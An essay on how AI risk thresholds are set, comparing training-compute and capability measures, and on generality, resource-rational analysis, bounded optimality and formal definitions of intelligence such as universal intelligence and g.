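# Generality, capability and AI risk thresholds

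## What an AI risk threshold measures

An AI risk threshold is a point on a measured scale. When an AI system crosses it, the people who build or run the system take on extra duties, such as testing it, reporting it to a government, adding safeguards, or stopping. Most thresholds now in force are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the system. Regulators can get that number cheaply and early, but the risk depends on what a system can do, across how many kinds of task, and how cheaply someone can run it, and none of these necessarily changes in proportion to the operation count.

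Older safety-critical industries often set thresholds directly on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. US aviation guidance limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate with similar confidence the chance that a given AI model helps someone build a biological weapon, so AI rules and company policies mostly use proxies, such as capability thresholds, which specify something a model can do, and compute thresholds, which specify an amount of computation. Koessler and colleagues regard capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a proxy for capability,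 which makes compute the less direct measure of risk.

An AI risk threshold can trigger closer scrutiny, or it can require safeguards or a halt. When a system crosses a trigger threshold, the developer notifies a regulator and runs tests, but nothing is yet forbidden. A false alarm leads only to some unnecessary testing, while a miss means that perhaps nobody examines the system at all, so a trigger can be crude as long as it misses little. A threshold that halts work should sit much closer to the actual danger, because a false alarm would stop the whole product. Koessler and colleagues accordingly use compute as the initial filter and capability as the main reason to add safeguards or pause.

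Some proposed treaties use compute thresholds both to ban AI training and to regulate it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. It distinguishes "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs licensing or monitoring. Three of the four proposals set both kinds for training, and each puts the strict threshold at 100 times the regulated one. The lowest of these three strict thresholds is $10^{24}$ operations and the highest is $10^{27}$.

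### Five things a threshold could measure

Scale means the resources put into a model: its training compute, its data, and its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training usually begins with pre-training on a very large body of data, followed by post-training, which refines the model for use. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an NVIDIA A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips ten weeks, if none idled.

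Inference is running a trained model to answer questions or take actions. It also uses computation, and a developer can often get better answers from an unchanged model by letting it compute for longer before it replies.

Capability is how difficult the tasks are that a system can do. Generality is how completely it covers the tasks up to the difficulty it can reach, whatever that difficulty is. Breadth is how many distinct kinds of task it does competently. People often treat the last two as one thing, and *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which sorts systems by "depth (performance)" and "breadth (generality)", does so explicitly. But a program that adds any two numbers of up to four digits without fail has no gaps in its small territory and very little breadth. A chatbot that handles fifty kinds of request, and gets an easy case wrong in each of them,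 has the breadth and also has the gaps. Generality depends on the pool of tasks under test, then, and a claim about it means little until someone says what the pool is. (A formal metric exists, which derives capability and generality from a plot of success rate against difficulty.)

Resource efficiency is performance per unit of a resource, which has to be specified. The resource may be data, training compute, running cost, or the number of actions a system takes to finish a task. A model can be efficient with one of these but not another.

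### Why they rise together in language models

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains most of the link between scale, capability and breadth. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. When developers increase parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, prediction improves smoothly along a power law, called a scaling law. The training text comes largely from the internet. It covers nearly every subject, and people produced it by arguing, calculating and remembering. A model that gets better at predicting all of this text also gets better at imitating those activities, so a single larger training run enables it to do both harder tasks and more kinds of task.

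AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. This statistical method looks for a few hidden quantities behind many correlated scores. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 74.5% of their shared variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. The two results are not fully independent, because both analyses used scores from the same public leaderboard. Kearns used a different leaderboard and also found a dominant factor, which appeared to be partly a proxy for model size.

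Efficiency tends to rise with the others for a different reason, which is that they all tend to improve over time. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. Later models tend to be larger and to use newer algorithms, data and post-training, so they get more performance out of each unit of training compute. Efficiency in running a model doesn't improve as consistently, because a larger model generally needs more computation for each word it produces.

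The link to generality is the weakest. A strong common factor means that a model that beats its rivals on one test tends to beat them on the others, but any model may still fail at some easy tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, calls current capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel on difficult benchmarks but still fail at some basic tasks.

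### What a single measure misses

These correlations describe a population of models built in broadly similar ways. A threshold rule applies to each system individually, including systems built differently and any designed to stay below the threshold.

Training compute has the best-documented gaps as a measure. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. A model can therefore improve as much as it would with ten times the training compute while the official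 count hardly changes. Inference isn't counted at all, and *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing training-compute regimes and found none that attaches a duty to it. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but defend it as a first filter because a developer can estimate it before training starts and outsiders, such as the companies renting out the chips, can check it.

An overall capability score also has gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale that predicts most benchmark results well, but it still finds models that specialise. One analysis of nearly the same data found a second pattern, strong coding with poor vision and mathematics, which was common in Anthropic's Claude models of the time. In Zhu's study, a single index explained 77% of the variance in held-out scores on benchmarks that imitate paid work. Three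 factors explained 81%, but this modest improvement reversed under some of the statistical methods Zhu tried. Losing that much information by using a single index hardly matters for ranking products, but it could matter for safety if the lost information concerned a dangerous skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

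### Five test cases

Five systems, some real and some typical of their kind, show that a system can rate high on one of these measures and low on another. The ratings are rough, and "low" scale means low compared with the largest models of the day.

| System | Scale | Capability | Generality | Breadth | Resource efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman chess engine | Low | Extreme at chess, none elsewhere | Low, unless chess is the whole pool | One kind of task | High per unit of training compute, at chess only |
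| Large model of biological sequences | Fairly high | High on genomic tasks | Good within biology, none outside | Many kinds within one science | Low per unit of running cost on long sequences |
| Cheap assistant for easy tasks | Low | Low | High | High | High per unit of running cost |
| Small model distilled from a large one | Low, if the large model's training is left out | Fairly high | Unknown until tested | Fairly high | High per unit of training compute and running cost |
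| Frontier language model | Very high | Very high | Fairly high, with odd gaps | Very high | High per unit of training compute beside older models; low per unit of running cost |

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is the standard chess example. Its strength came mainly from searching huge numbers of positions during play, so it would have scored almost zero on a measure of training compute. It could not play checkers, as *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* points out. The same essay contrasts it with AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, whose method, with some changes, later broke records in chess and did well at Atari video games. That method was general, but each program trained with it could play only its own game. A threshold on raw performance that a chess engine can trigger would flag a harmless system.

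The biological model, Evo 2, raises the opposite worry. It learned from DNA much as a language model learns from text. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) reports that it comes in versions of 7 and 40 billion parameters and that its training corpus has over 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic code. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger version took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. On that number alone, the lowest of the treaty bans would cover it, but the $10^{25}$ threshold in European law would not. Running the model also takes substantial hardware. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even the smaller version needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 chips to process a sequence of a million letters, on a server that cost $250,000 or more in 2025.

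Whether Evo 2 counts as general depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* lists it among general-purpose systems because people can adapt such models to many biological tasks. It would not count under a definition that also required tasks outside biology, such as booking travel. A model's subject matters more for risk than whether it is called general, since a model that helps chemists find medicines may also help someone else find toxins.

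The cheap assistant reliably sets reminders, answers simple questions and fills in forms, but fails at hard requests. It would easily pass a threshold based on the number of task types a system can handle, yet by most accounts it is the least alarming of the five systems after the chess engine.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as a way to reach comparable capabilities with substantially less compute, possibly little enough to fall below a regulatory threshold. The small model looks unusually efficient if only its own training compute is counted, but including the large model's training makes its scale high and its efficiency ordinary.

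*Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Such a model would cross almost any proposed threshold, so it is a poor test of which one is right. It matters here because the current rules were written with such models in mind.

### Where the question comes from

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge first put the question in this form while leading the project *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks* at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, recommended $220,000 for the project. In the project description, the two researchers compare a machine translation system,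 built for one task, with a home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks, and ask whether the added generality brings added risk.

The project then asked how generality relates to capability, computational resources and ultimately risk, and what safe trade-offs exist between general systems of limited capability and narrower ones of higher capability. It also asked whether "breadth growth" could replace "the monolithic notion of performance explosion", the familiar idea that intelligence is a single quantity that drives its own growth until it is out of control. If that idea were right, one threshold on one score would be enough, provided it was set low enough. If systems progress instead by taking on new kinds of task, a regulator would want to know which kinds, and in what order. Language models have so far improved in performance and breadth together, so "replace" seems too strong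 for them, but the question remains open for systems built in other ways.

An early paper under the grant, *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, sorted systems into types, such as "menu" systems with a fixed repertoire of tasks and general systems without one. It left treating generality as a quantity for later work, which Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) took up in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*. They expected risk to grow with both capability and generality, but with exceptions. A very incompetent system is dangerous because it fails at its job. And at a fixed level of capability, more generality makes a system easier to predict, because its failures cluster among the hard tasks, where people can expect them. They also suggested that capability and generality might not vary independently, because the further a system specialises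 in some problems, the less computation it may have left for the rest.

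## Resource-rational models: acting well with limited computation

Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggested that a specialised system may have less computation left for other problems. They assumed that computation is scarce and that the system uses it sensibly. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about what sensible use means. Their work offers a way to judge how good a program is separately from how much hardware it runs on, whereas a raw performance score combines the two.

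### From good enough to best possible

The classical theory of rational choice ignores the time and computation needed to make a decision. In this theory, an agent (anything that perceives and acts) considers every possible outcome of each action, multiplies each outcome's utility (how good it is) by its probability, and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. Nobody can do this in chess, let alone in ordinary life. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program built to find the best possible move might take $10^{50}$ times too long, and so would lose every game on time.

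Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, proposed studying "bounded rationality" instead. His best-known example is satisficing, in which an agent looks until it finds an option that reaches a preset "aspiration level", as a house-seller might take the first offer above a certain price. This describes many people and firms well, but it leaves open whether a quite different procedure would serve them better. According to Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, a talk on limited resources and intelligence, Simon made clear in a letter that he had left the idea ambiguous on purpose, to prompt people to think about alternatives.

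The statistician I. J. Good made a more exact proposal, that an agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. But the agent must then decide which thoughts are worth having, and that decision also takes thought. Russell and Subramanian note that this problem is often harder than the original one.

They avoid the regress by optimising over programs. A designer chooses a program once, and the program then generates all the agent's thinking and acting. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better:

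$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p \,\in\, P_M} \; V(p, M, \mathcal{E})$$

$M$ is the machine, with its particular speed and memory, and $p$ is a program from $P_M$, the set of all programs that $M$ can run. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments the agent might meet, each with a probability, and $V$ is the average utility of running $p$ on $M$, weighted by those probabilities. The argmax selects $p^{*}$, the program with the highest $V$. Computation time needs no separate term, because a program that computes for too long acts too late and gets a worse result. At least one program is always optimal, because a machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory, for example, can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs.

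### Resource-rational analysis

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied this idea to people. The machine becomes a brain, and the program becomes a heuristic, a simple procedure for reaching a judgement or decision. Strictly, the optimisation should cover a whole lifetime. Lieder and Griffiths make it manageable by cutting life into episodes and charging each decision for the time and attention that it takes away from later ones:

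$$h^{*}(s_0, B, E) = \operatorname{argmax}_{h \in H_B} \; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \mid h, s_0, B, E\big]$$

$B$ is the brain, $H_B$ is the set of heuristics it can carry out, and $h$ is one of these. $E$ is the environment. The starting point $s_0$ combines what the person observes with what they already believe. $\mathbb{E}$ is a probability-weighted average, given the terms to the right of the bar, and $u(\text{result})$ is the utility of the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes ($t_h$), how much mental capacity it uses ($\rho$), and the value a unit of that capacity would have produced elsewhere in a unit of time ($\lambda$). The resource-rational heuristic, $h^{*}$, is the one whose benefit exceeds its cost by the most. Lieder and Griffiths also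 give a less strict version, which replaces the true environment with the information that the person or their ancestors could have acquired about it.

The method has five steps:

1. State the problem that some part of the mind solves, and what a perfect solution would be.
2. Assume a class of procedures that the mind could use to approximate that solution, what those procedures cost, and what extra accuracy is worth.
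3. Work out which procedure in the class gives the best balance of accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do in experiments.
5. Where the two differ, revise the assumed problem or the assumed costs and go round again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

Griffiths illustrates resource rationality with fear of plane crashes and shark attacks, whose probability people badly overestimate. Suppose a person judges a plan by imagining a few ways it might turn out. If outcomes came to mind as often as they occur, a small sample would usually miss a rare disaster. Even in Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, ten imagined pulls of the trigger would all be harmless about 16% of the time. The person's estimate of the plan's value varies least from sample to sample if they imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size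 of its utility, good or bad. Disasters then come to mind more often than they occur, which is a bias by the classical standard but a good policy for someone who can imagine only a few outcomes.

### A worked example

In a simpler case, an agent must choose between two answers and earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. It can first collect samples of evidence, each of which independently points to the right answer with probability 0.7, and it goes with the majority. With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right (probability 0.343) or exactly two are (0.441), for a total of 0.784. Adding one sample to an odd number doesn't improve accuracy, because the extra sample can change the decision only by creating a tie, which the agent breaks by tossing a coin.

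| Samples | Accuracy | Net score at 0.02 per sample | Net score at 0.05 per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.680 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 | 0.587 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 | 0.524 |

Five samples are best if each one lowers the agent's score by 0.02, and one is best if each lowers it by 0.05. Someone who looked only at accuracy would rate the one-sample agent well below the five-sample agent, 70% against 84%, although each has chosen the best number of samples for its circumstances. Russell and Subramanian proved a general result of the same form. If an agent can choose among procedures, where procedure $i$ has quality $q_i$ and takes time $t_i$, and each unit of time lowers the agent's score by $c$, the best program is the single procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$.

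Five samples are best only among programs that fix the number in advance. Another program keeps sampling until one answer leads the other by three. It uses 6.4 samples on average and is right 92.7% of the time, while a fixed vote would need thirteen samples to exceed that accuracy. After a penalty of 0.02 per sample, it scores 0.799, compared with 0.737 for the best fixed vote. The samples are equally informative and carry the same penalty in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the program's rule for when to stop.

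### Program quality apart from the machine

A worse program can often make up the difference on a faster machine. If the fixed vote ran on a machine about 1.8 times as fast, so that each sample cost 0.0114 instead of 0.02, it would also net 0.799. Russell and Subramanian built a second, weaker standard around this kind of substitution, which they call asymptotic bounded optimality. A program $p$ meets it if there are two fixed numbers, $k$ and $n_0$, for which

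$$V_{\min}(p, kM, n) \;\geq\; V_{\min}(p', M, n) \quad \text{for every } p' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

Here $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster or given $k$ times the memory, $n$ measures how complex an environment is, $V_{\min}$ is a program's worst result in any environment of that complexity, and $p'$ is any rival program. There must be some fixed factor $k$ such that, at every complexity above $n_0$, the program's worst result on $kM$ is at least as good as any rival's on $M$. Computer scientists judge algorithms in roughly this way. They care little if one sorting method takes twice as long as another, but a lot if its running time grows with the square of the list's length.

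Russell and Subramanian also define a version that uses average results instead of the worst, and it fits the sampling example. As sampling gets faster, the fixed vote needs a larger speed-up to match the cleverer program, but the required speed-up levels off at a factor of about four if both programs use their best settings. The two are therefore equally good by the asymptotic standard. A program that always takes one sample fails the standard, because no machine, however fast, will make it right more than 70% of the time. The standard thus counts a fault against a program only if better hardware could never fix it. This is about as close as the theory comes to measuring a program's quality separately from scale.

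An agent may not know how much time it will have. Russell and Subramanian construct a "universal" program that runs the best program for a deadline of one time unit, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, keeping its best finished answer ready. On a machine four times as fast, this program always does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadline. This kind of versatility therefore requires at most a constant factor more speed, provided that the component programs are themselves optimal.

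One limit of bounded optimality is that it depends on the set of environments. A chess engine could be bounded-optimal in a world that consisted only of chess, so optimality implies nothing about breadth until someone decides which tasks count and how much weight each one gets. Dividing a fixed budget of computation among a chosen set of tasks is one way to derive how capability and generality are related. Another limit is that the asymptotic test ignores constant factors. A program may pass even if it needs a machine a hundred times faster, which would cost more. Russell and Subramanian say they would be content with such a program unless the speedup factor $k$ were enormous.

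The best program can also change with the machine. Russell and Subramanian speculate that good designs stay good over a wide range of machine sizes, except on machines so small that slight changes alter the best design or so powerful that they can compute the classical answer. They may be right, but their proofs cover only very simple agents. They are less hopeful about agents that learn, because an agent whose program is too small may have no stable best design and may have to keep rewriting itself.

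I think the most serious limit of bounded optimality, as a way to separate quality from scale, is that $V$ accounts for the resources used to run a program but not those used to find it. A program might be efficient because somebody, or evolution, carried out a vast search beforehand. Bounded optimality separates the program from the machine that runs it, but not from the resources that went into producing it, which are most of what "scale" means.

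### One mechanism or several

A limited agent that faces many kinds of situation has to choose between one general mechanism and several special ones. Russell and Subramanian's theorems favour a single procedure when the deadline or the penalty for delay is known. When the deadline is uncertain, several can be better. Their example is a simulated mail sorter that reads postcodes and must route each letter before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. They gave it 40 neural networks, the slower ones more accurate, and compared the best sequence of networks with the best single network. At about six letters a minute, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. When a letter came early, the sorter already had a quick answer it could use. As arrival times became more erratic, the single network's performance fell but the sequence's did not.

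Many psychologists believe that people have a similar arrangement, with a fast system that makes mistakes and a slow one that is more accurate. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked when two would be the right number. Their agent must select one system for each decision from a limited set of systems that do different amounts of computation. A larger set allows a closer fit to each situation but makes the selection harder. They studied a single choice between two alternatives, and then planning over several steps with uncertain results. The best number of systems depended on how variable the environment is and how much effort it takes to select among them. Where two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other slow and accurate. The follow-up paper, *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*,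 offers the same trade-off as a possible explanation for why people should have two systems "rather than, say, one or 93".

The sampling example illustrates the trade-off, though the numbers here are not from Milli and colleagues' model. Suppose that each sample lowers an agent's score by 0.05 in half of its decisions and by 0.02 in the other half. An agent with one fixed habit does best by always taking three samples, for an average net score of 0.679. An agent with two habits, taking one sample when the deduction is 0.05 and five when it is 0.02, averages 0.693. The second habit is worth having only if telling the two kinds of decision apart lowers the average score by less than about 0.014, which is less than the deduction for one sample at the lower rate. If the lower rate were only 0.002 per sample, the advantage of two habits would grow to about 0.084, so the second habit would be worth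 having even if telling the decisions apart lowered the score by much more.

Adding a slow system doesn't always help an agent. Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015), in *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, simulated populations of agents that competed for resources, and found that selection sometimes favoured rigid but rapid processing over deliberation. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, offer a rival explanation of why two systems exist, based on compression. In their model, an agent benefits from keeping the description of its own behaviour short, and having a simple mechanism alongside a complex one helps it do so. So even if people do have two systems, that is only weak evidence for Milli and colleagues' account.

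Milli and colleagues' systems differ in how much they compute, not in subject matter. In *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, Musslick and Cohen (2021) address a separate question, whether a mind should use the same machinery for different tasks. They begin by asking why people can hardly do two demanding tasks at once, such as planning a grocery list while doing mental arithmetic, even though the brain has billions of neurons working in parallel. They attribute the limit to shared representations, which are patterns of brain activity that several tasks use. The traditional explanation is a central processor that handles one task at a time.

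A classic experiment by L. H. Shaffer, described in detail in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the idea. Participants learned fairly quickly to repeat words they heard while typing different words they saw. But they found it virtually impossible, even after long practice, to type the words they heard while reading aloud the words they saw. Both conditions kept the ears, eyes, voice and hands equally busy. Repeating speech needs only the sounds of words, and copy-typing needs only their spelling, so people can do both at once. Typing heard words means turning sound into spelling, and reading aloud means turning spelling into sound, so each task needs both representations, and needs them for different words.

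A brain would share representations between tasks despite this interference because sharing speeds up learning. A person who already has a representation of word sounds can reuse it for a new task instead of building one from nothing. Three kinds of input and three kinds of response make nine possible tasks. A network could learn one representation for each kind of input and use it for three tasks, or learn nine separate ones. Separate representations let it perform tasks simultaneously, but *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) explains that they take longer to learn because nothing learned for one task helps with another. Earlier work had established this trade-off in small networks on simple synthetic tasks, and the paper reports that it also holds in deep networks on more complex tasks.

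Which arrangement is better depends on how long the agent has. According to Musslick and Cohen, the immediate rewards of learning a task quickly may often outweigh the larger but later rewards of being able to do it alongside others. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) models an ideal agent that weighs faster learning against the gains from working in parallel. Sharing representations between tasks is better when it greatly speeds up learning, when doing tasks one after another carries only a small penalty, and when the agent has limited time ahead of it. Practice can shift the balance. People who rehearse two tasks together get better at combining them, and Musslick and Cohen cite evidence that the brain separates the two tasks' representations as people improve.

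On this account, a limited agent should begin with general machinery and build special machinery for whatever it does often. General machinery lets the agent handle a wide range of tasks with relatively little experience, but only one at a time. Musslick and Cohen add that more general representations can cause more conflict, which may be why tasks that involve language demand so much concentration. More broadly, *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* (Del Giudice and Crespi, 2018) treats flexibility, performance, efficiency and robustness as properties that compete with one another in any goal-directed system.

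### Can anything find the optimum?

The most fundamental objection to resource rationality, raised by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, is that working out the best use of limited resources may itself be intractable. A problem is intractable when the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no physical process could solve any but small cases. Choosing the best of all the heuristics a brain could run looks like such a problem. If it is, a theory that assumes the brain has solved it cannot explain behaviour.

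Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve it, because in most cases evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good heuristic for them to use. This removes the regress in Good's proposal, but those processes still have to search for the heuristic. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) compares resource rationality with two other theories of how minds cope with intractability, the adaptive toolbox (a stock of simple heuristics) and massive modularity (a large number of specialised modules). It argues that all three move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution without solving it. Its models rule out trivial solutions. For example, they cap the number of modules so that a mind can't be a giant look-up table with one module for every few situations.

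A better reply is to give up exact optimality. Lieder and Griffiths concede that the mechanisms of adaptation are limited too, and that nobody should expect heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. A learner can still improve by trial and error. *Learning to select computations* (2017) cites evidence that people learn from experience which computations are worth doing, and gives a proof of concept in which an artificial agent learns nearly optimal policies for selecting computations, also from experience. In simple cases the optimum isn't hard to find. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm whose running time grows only with the networks' total running time multiplied by the square of the number of networks.

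None of this proves that evolution or learning gets close to the optimum in a problem as large as a human life, and for intractable problems a good approximation can be as hard to find as the exact answer. I think this is a decisive objection to the claim that real minds are optimal. It is a much weaker objection to using the optimum as a benchmark, since a researcher can compute it for a small laboratory task and measure how far people fall short.

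### Can the theory fit anything?

Critics also worry that a modeller can choose the constraints after seeing the behaviour. In the sampling example, taking five samples is optimal if each costs 0.02, taking three is optimal at 0.03, and taking one is optimal at 0.05, so a modeller who is free to choose the cost can make any of these look rational. The modeller can also choose which programs to permit. At 0.05 per sample, a program that waits for a lead of two earns a net 0.672, compared with 0.650 for a single sample, so taking one sample is optimal only if the modeller excludes that program. The fifth step of the method adds to the worry because it has the researcher revise the assumed costs when the predictions fail.

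The obvious remedy is to measure separately the resources each computation uses, or to estimate them in one task and hold the estimate fixed in the next. An estimate fitted to one experiment also commits the modeller to predictions about others, such as that people should take fewer samples when each one uses more resources. The models can also show that people fall short of resource-rationality. *Beyond bounded rationality* (Lieder, 2018) used an automatic method to derive resource-rational heuristics for choices among several gambles, and estimated that people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. The method also found a heuristic that psychologists hadn't described before and that people appear to use often, so the framework can do more than redescribe known behaviour.

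The 88% still depends on the operations that Lieder assumed and the penalties for using them. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for generating models, not as a finished theory of the mind. That is a fair defence, but it means that experiments can refute a particular model and not the method. Anyone who calls an agent resource-rational therefore needs to say which resources they mean, how heavily their use is penalised, and how they established both.

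### Scarcity as part of intelligence

All of the work above treats limited resources as a constraint that makes an agent perform worse, whereas Griffiths argues that managing them across many different problems is part of what makes human intelligence general. He notes that Garry Kasparov used about as much energy as a light bulb when he played Deep Blue. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) attributes both people's errors and their flexibility to limited resources. An agent that can't do a full calculation has to rely on heuristics, which sometimes fail, and has to be good at choosing which computations to run for each new problem.

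Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, puts scarcity into the definition itself. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while it has insufficient knowledge and resources. Insufficiency has a specific meaning for Wang. The system has finite processing power, it works in real time, so that new tasks can arrive at any moment and may be urgent, and it is open to tasks whose content its designer did not foresee. A program that solves a hard problem by running a complete, correct algorithm with all the time it needs is useful, but on this view it isn't displaying intelligence. (François Chollet and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about AI, have also proposed definitions that centre on efficiency.)

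Oddly, under Wang's definition, a being with unlimited time and knowledge that always chose correctly would not count as intelligent. Wang can answer that such a being would have no use for intelligence, since it would never have to guess, prioritise or learn. The definition does distinguish intelligence from both scale and capability, because more hardware may let a system do more without making it more intelligent. But it doesn't supply a unit of measurement, and a small system and an enormous one can both adapt under scarcity while differing vastly in what they can do.

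## Defining generality apart from capability

Unlike Wang's definition, most formal definitions of intelligence produce a single number, which combines how hard a system's tasks are with how completely the system covers them. Treating a weak all-rounder differently from a strong specialist requires two numbers, and Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed a pair in 2021. The two are mathematically separate, but both depend heavily on the measure of task difficulty.

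### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, define intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. An agent's universal intelligence is

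$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $E$ is the set of all environments $\mu$ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

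A specialized system scores poorly on this measure. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and usually repeats whatever worked best. Deep Blue earns little reward outside chess, and chess has a small weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe.

But nobody can recover capability and generality from the total. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others would score 0.5, and so would an agent that earns four-sevenths of the reward in all three.

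The formula doesn't separate out scale either, because it places no limit on how much the agent computes. Resource-rational analysis, by contrast, starts from that limit. The top-scoring agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future, which no real machine could do. The measure itself can't be computed either, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

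Most of the criticism has been about the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

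The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. Changing the machine alters every $K(\mu)$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but $K$ is in the exponent, so a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that one can choose a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a world in which any departure from a prescribed behaviour permanently ends all reward. An agent that follows the prescribed behaviour then scores almost as high as any agent can, even if that behaviour is to do nothing.

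### What g does and doesn't measure

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one cognitive test usually did well on others. He attributed these correlations to a single hidden factor, which he called *g*. Psychologists use it as a measure of general intelligence. Zhu's main factor in language-model scores is the same kind of quantity.

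Factor analysis needs a population because it works on the differences between individuals. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) note that anyone can copy an AI program, so someone could add many copies of an odd specialist to the population. With enough copies, the other agents become the odd ones, although none of them has changed.

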